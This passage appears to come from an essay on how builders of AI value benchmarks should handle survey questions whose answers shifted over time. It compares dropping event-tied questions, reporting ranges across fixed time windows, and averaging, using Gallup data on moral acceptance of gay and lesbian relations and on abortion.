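Dropping questions that are closely tied to an event is more honest, because the builder doesn't have to invent the views of a calmer public. It suits questions whose meaning changed, such as whether the Supreme Court should overturn Roe. But as a general policy, it would remove abortion, immigration, defence and trust in scientists, which are among the subjects where people most want to know whose values an AI system follows.

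Reporting a range loses the least information. The builder can publish the latest reading together with the averages for windows fixed in advance, and an AI system can rely on a conclusion only if it holds across the whole range. By this test, a snapshot would support the conclusion that most Americans in 2022 considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable, because every window gives at least 63.9%. The test would rule out the conclusion that most wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances, because the latest reading is above 50% but the three longer windows are below it.

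Gallup's 2026 figure for gay and lesbian relations, 62%, is already below the lowest figure from the four windows, so the range is not a margin of error. A range also lets users quote whichever end they prefer, and some applications need a single distribution of answers. For those applications, the latest reliable reading, with the averages stored beside it, is usually the better default because it at least describes the public at a known date.

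Averaging reduces sampling error, and it is safest where opinion is steady and the survey method hasn't changed, as with many basic values. Where the events of 2020–2022 changed opinion most, a builder who averages is assuming that the changes were temporary.
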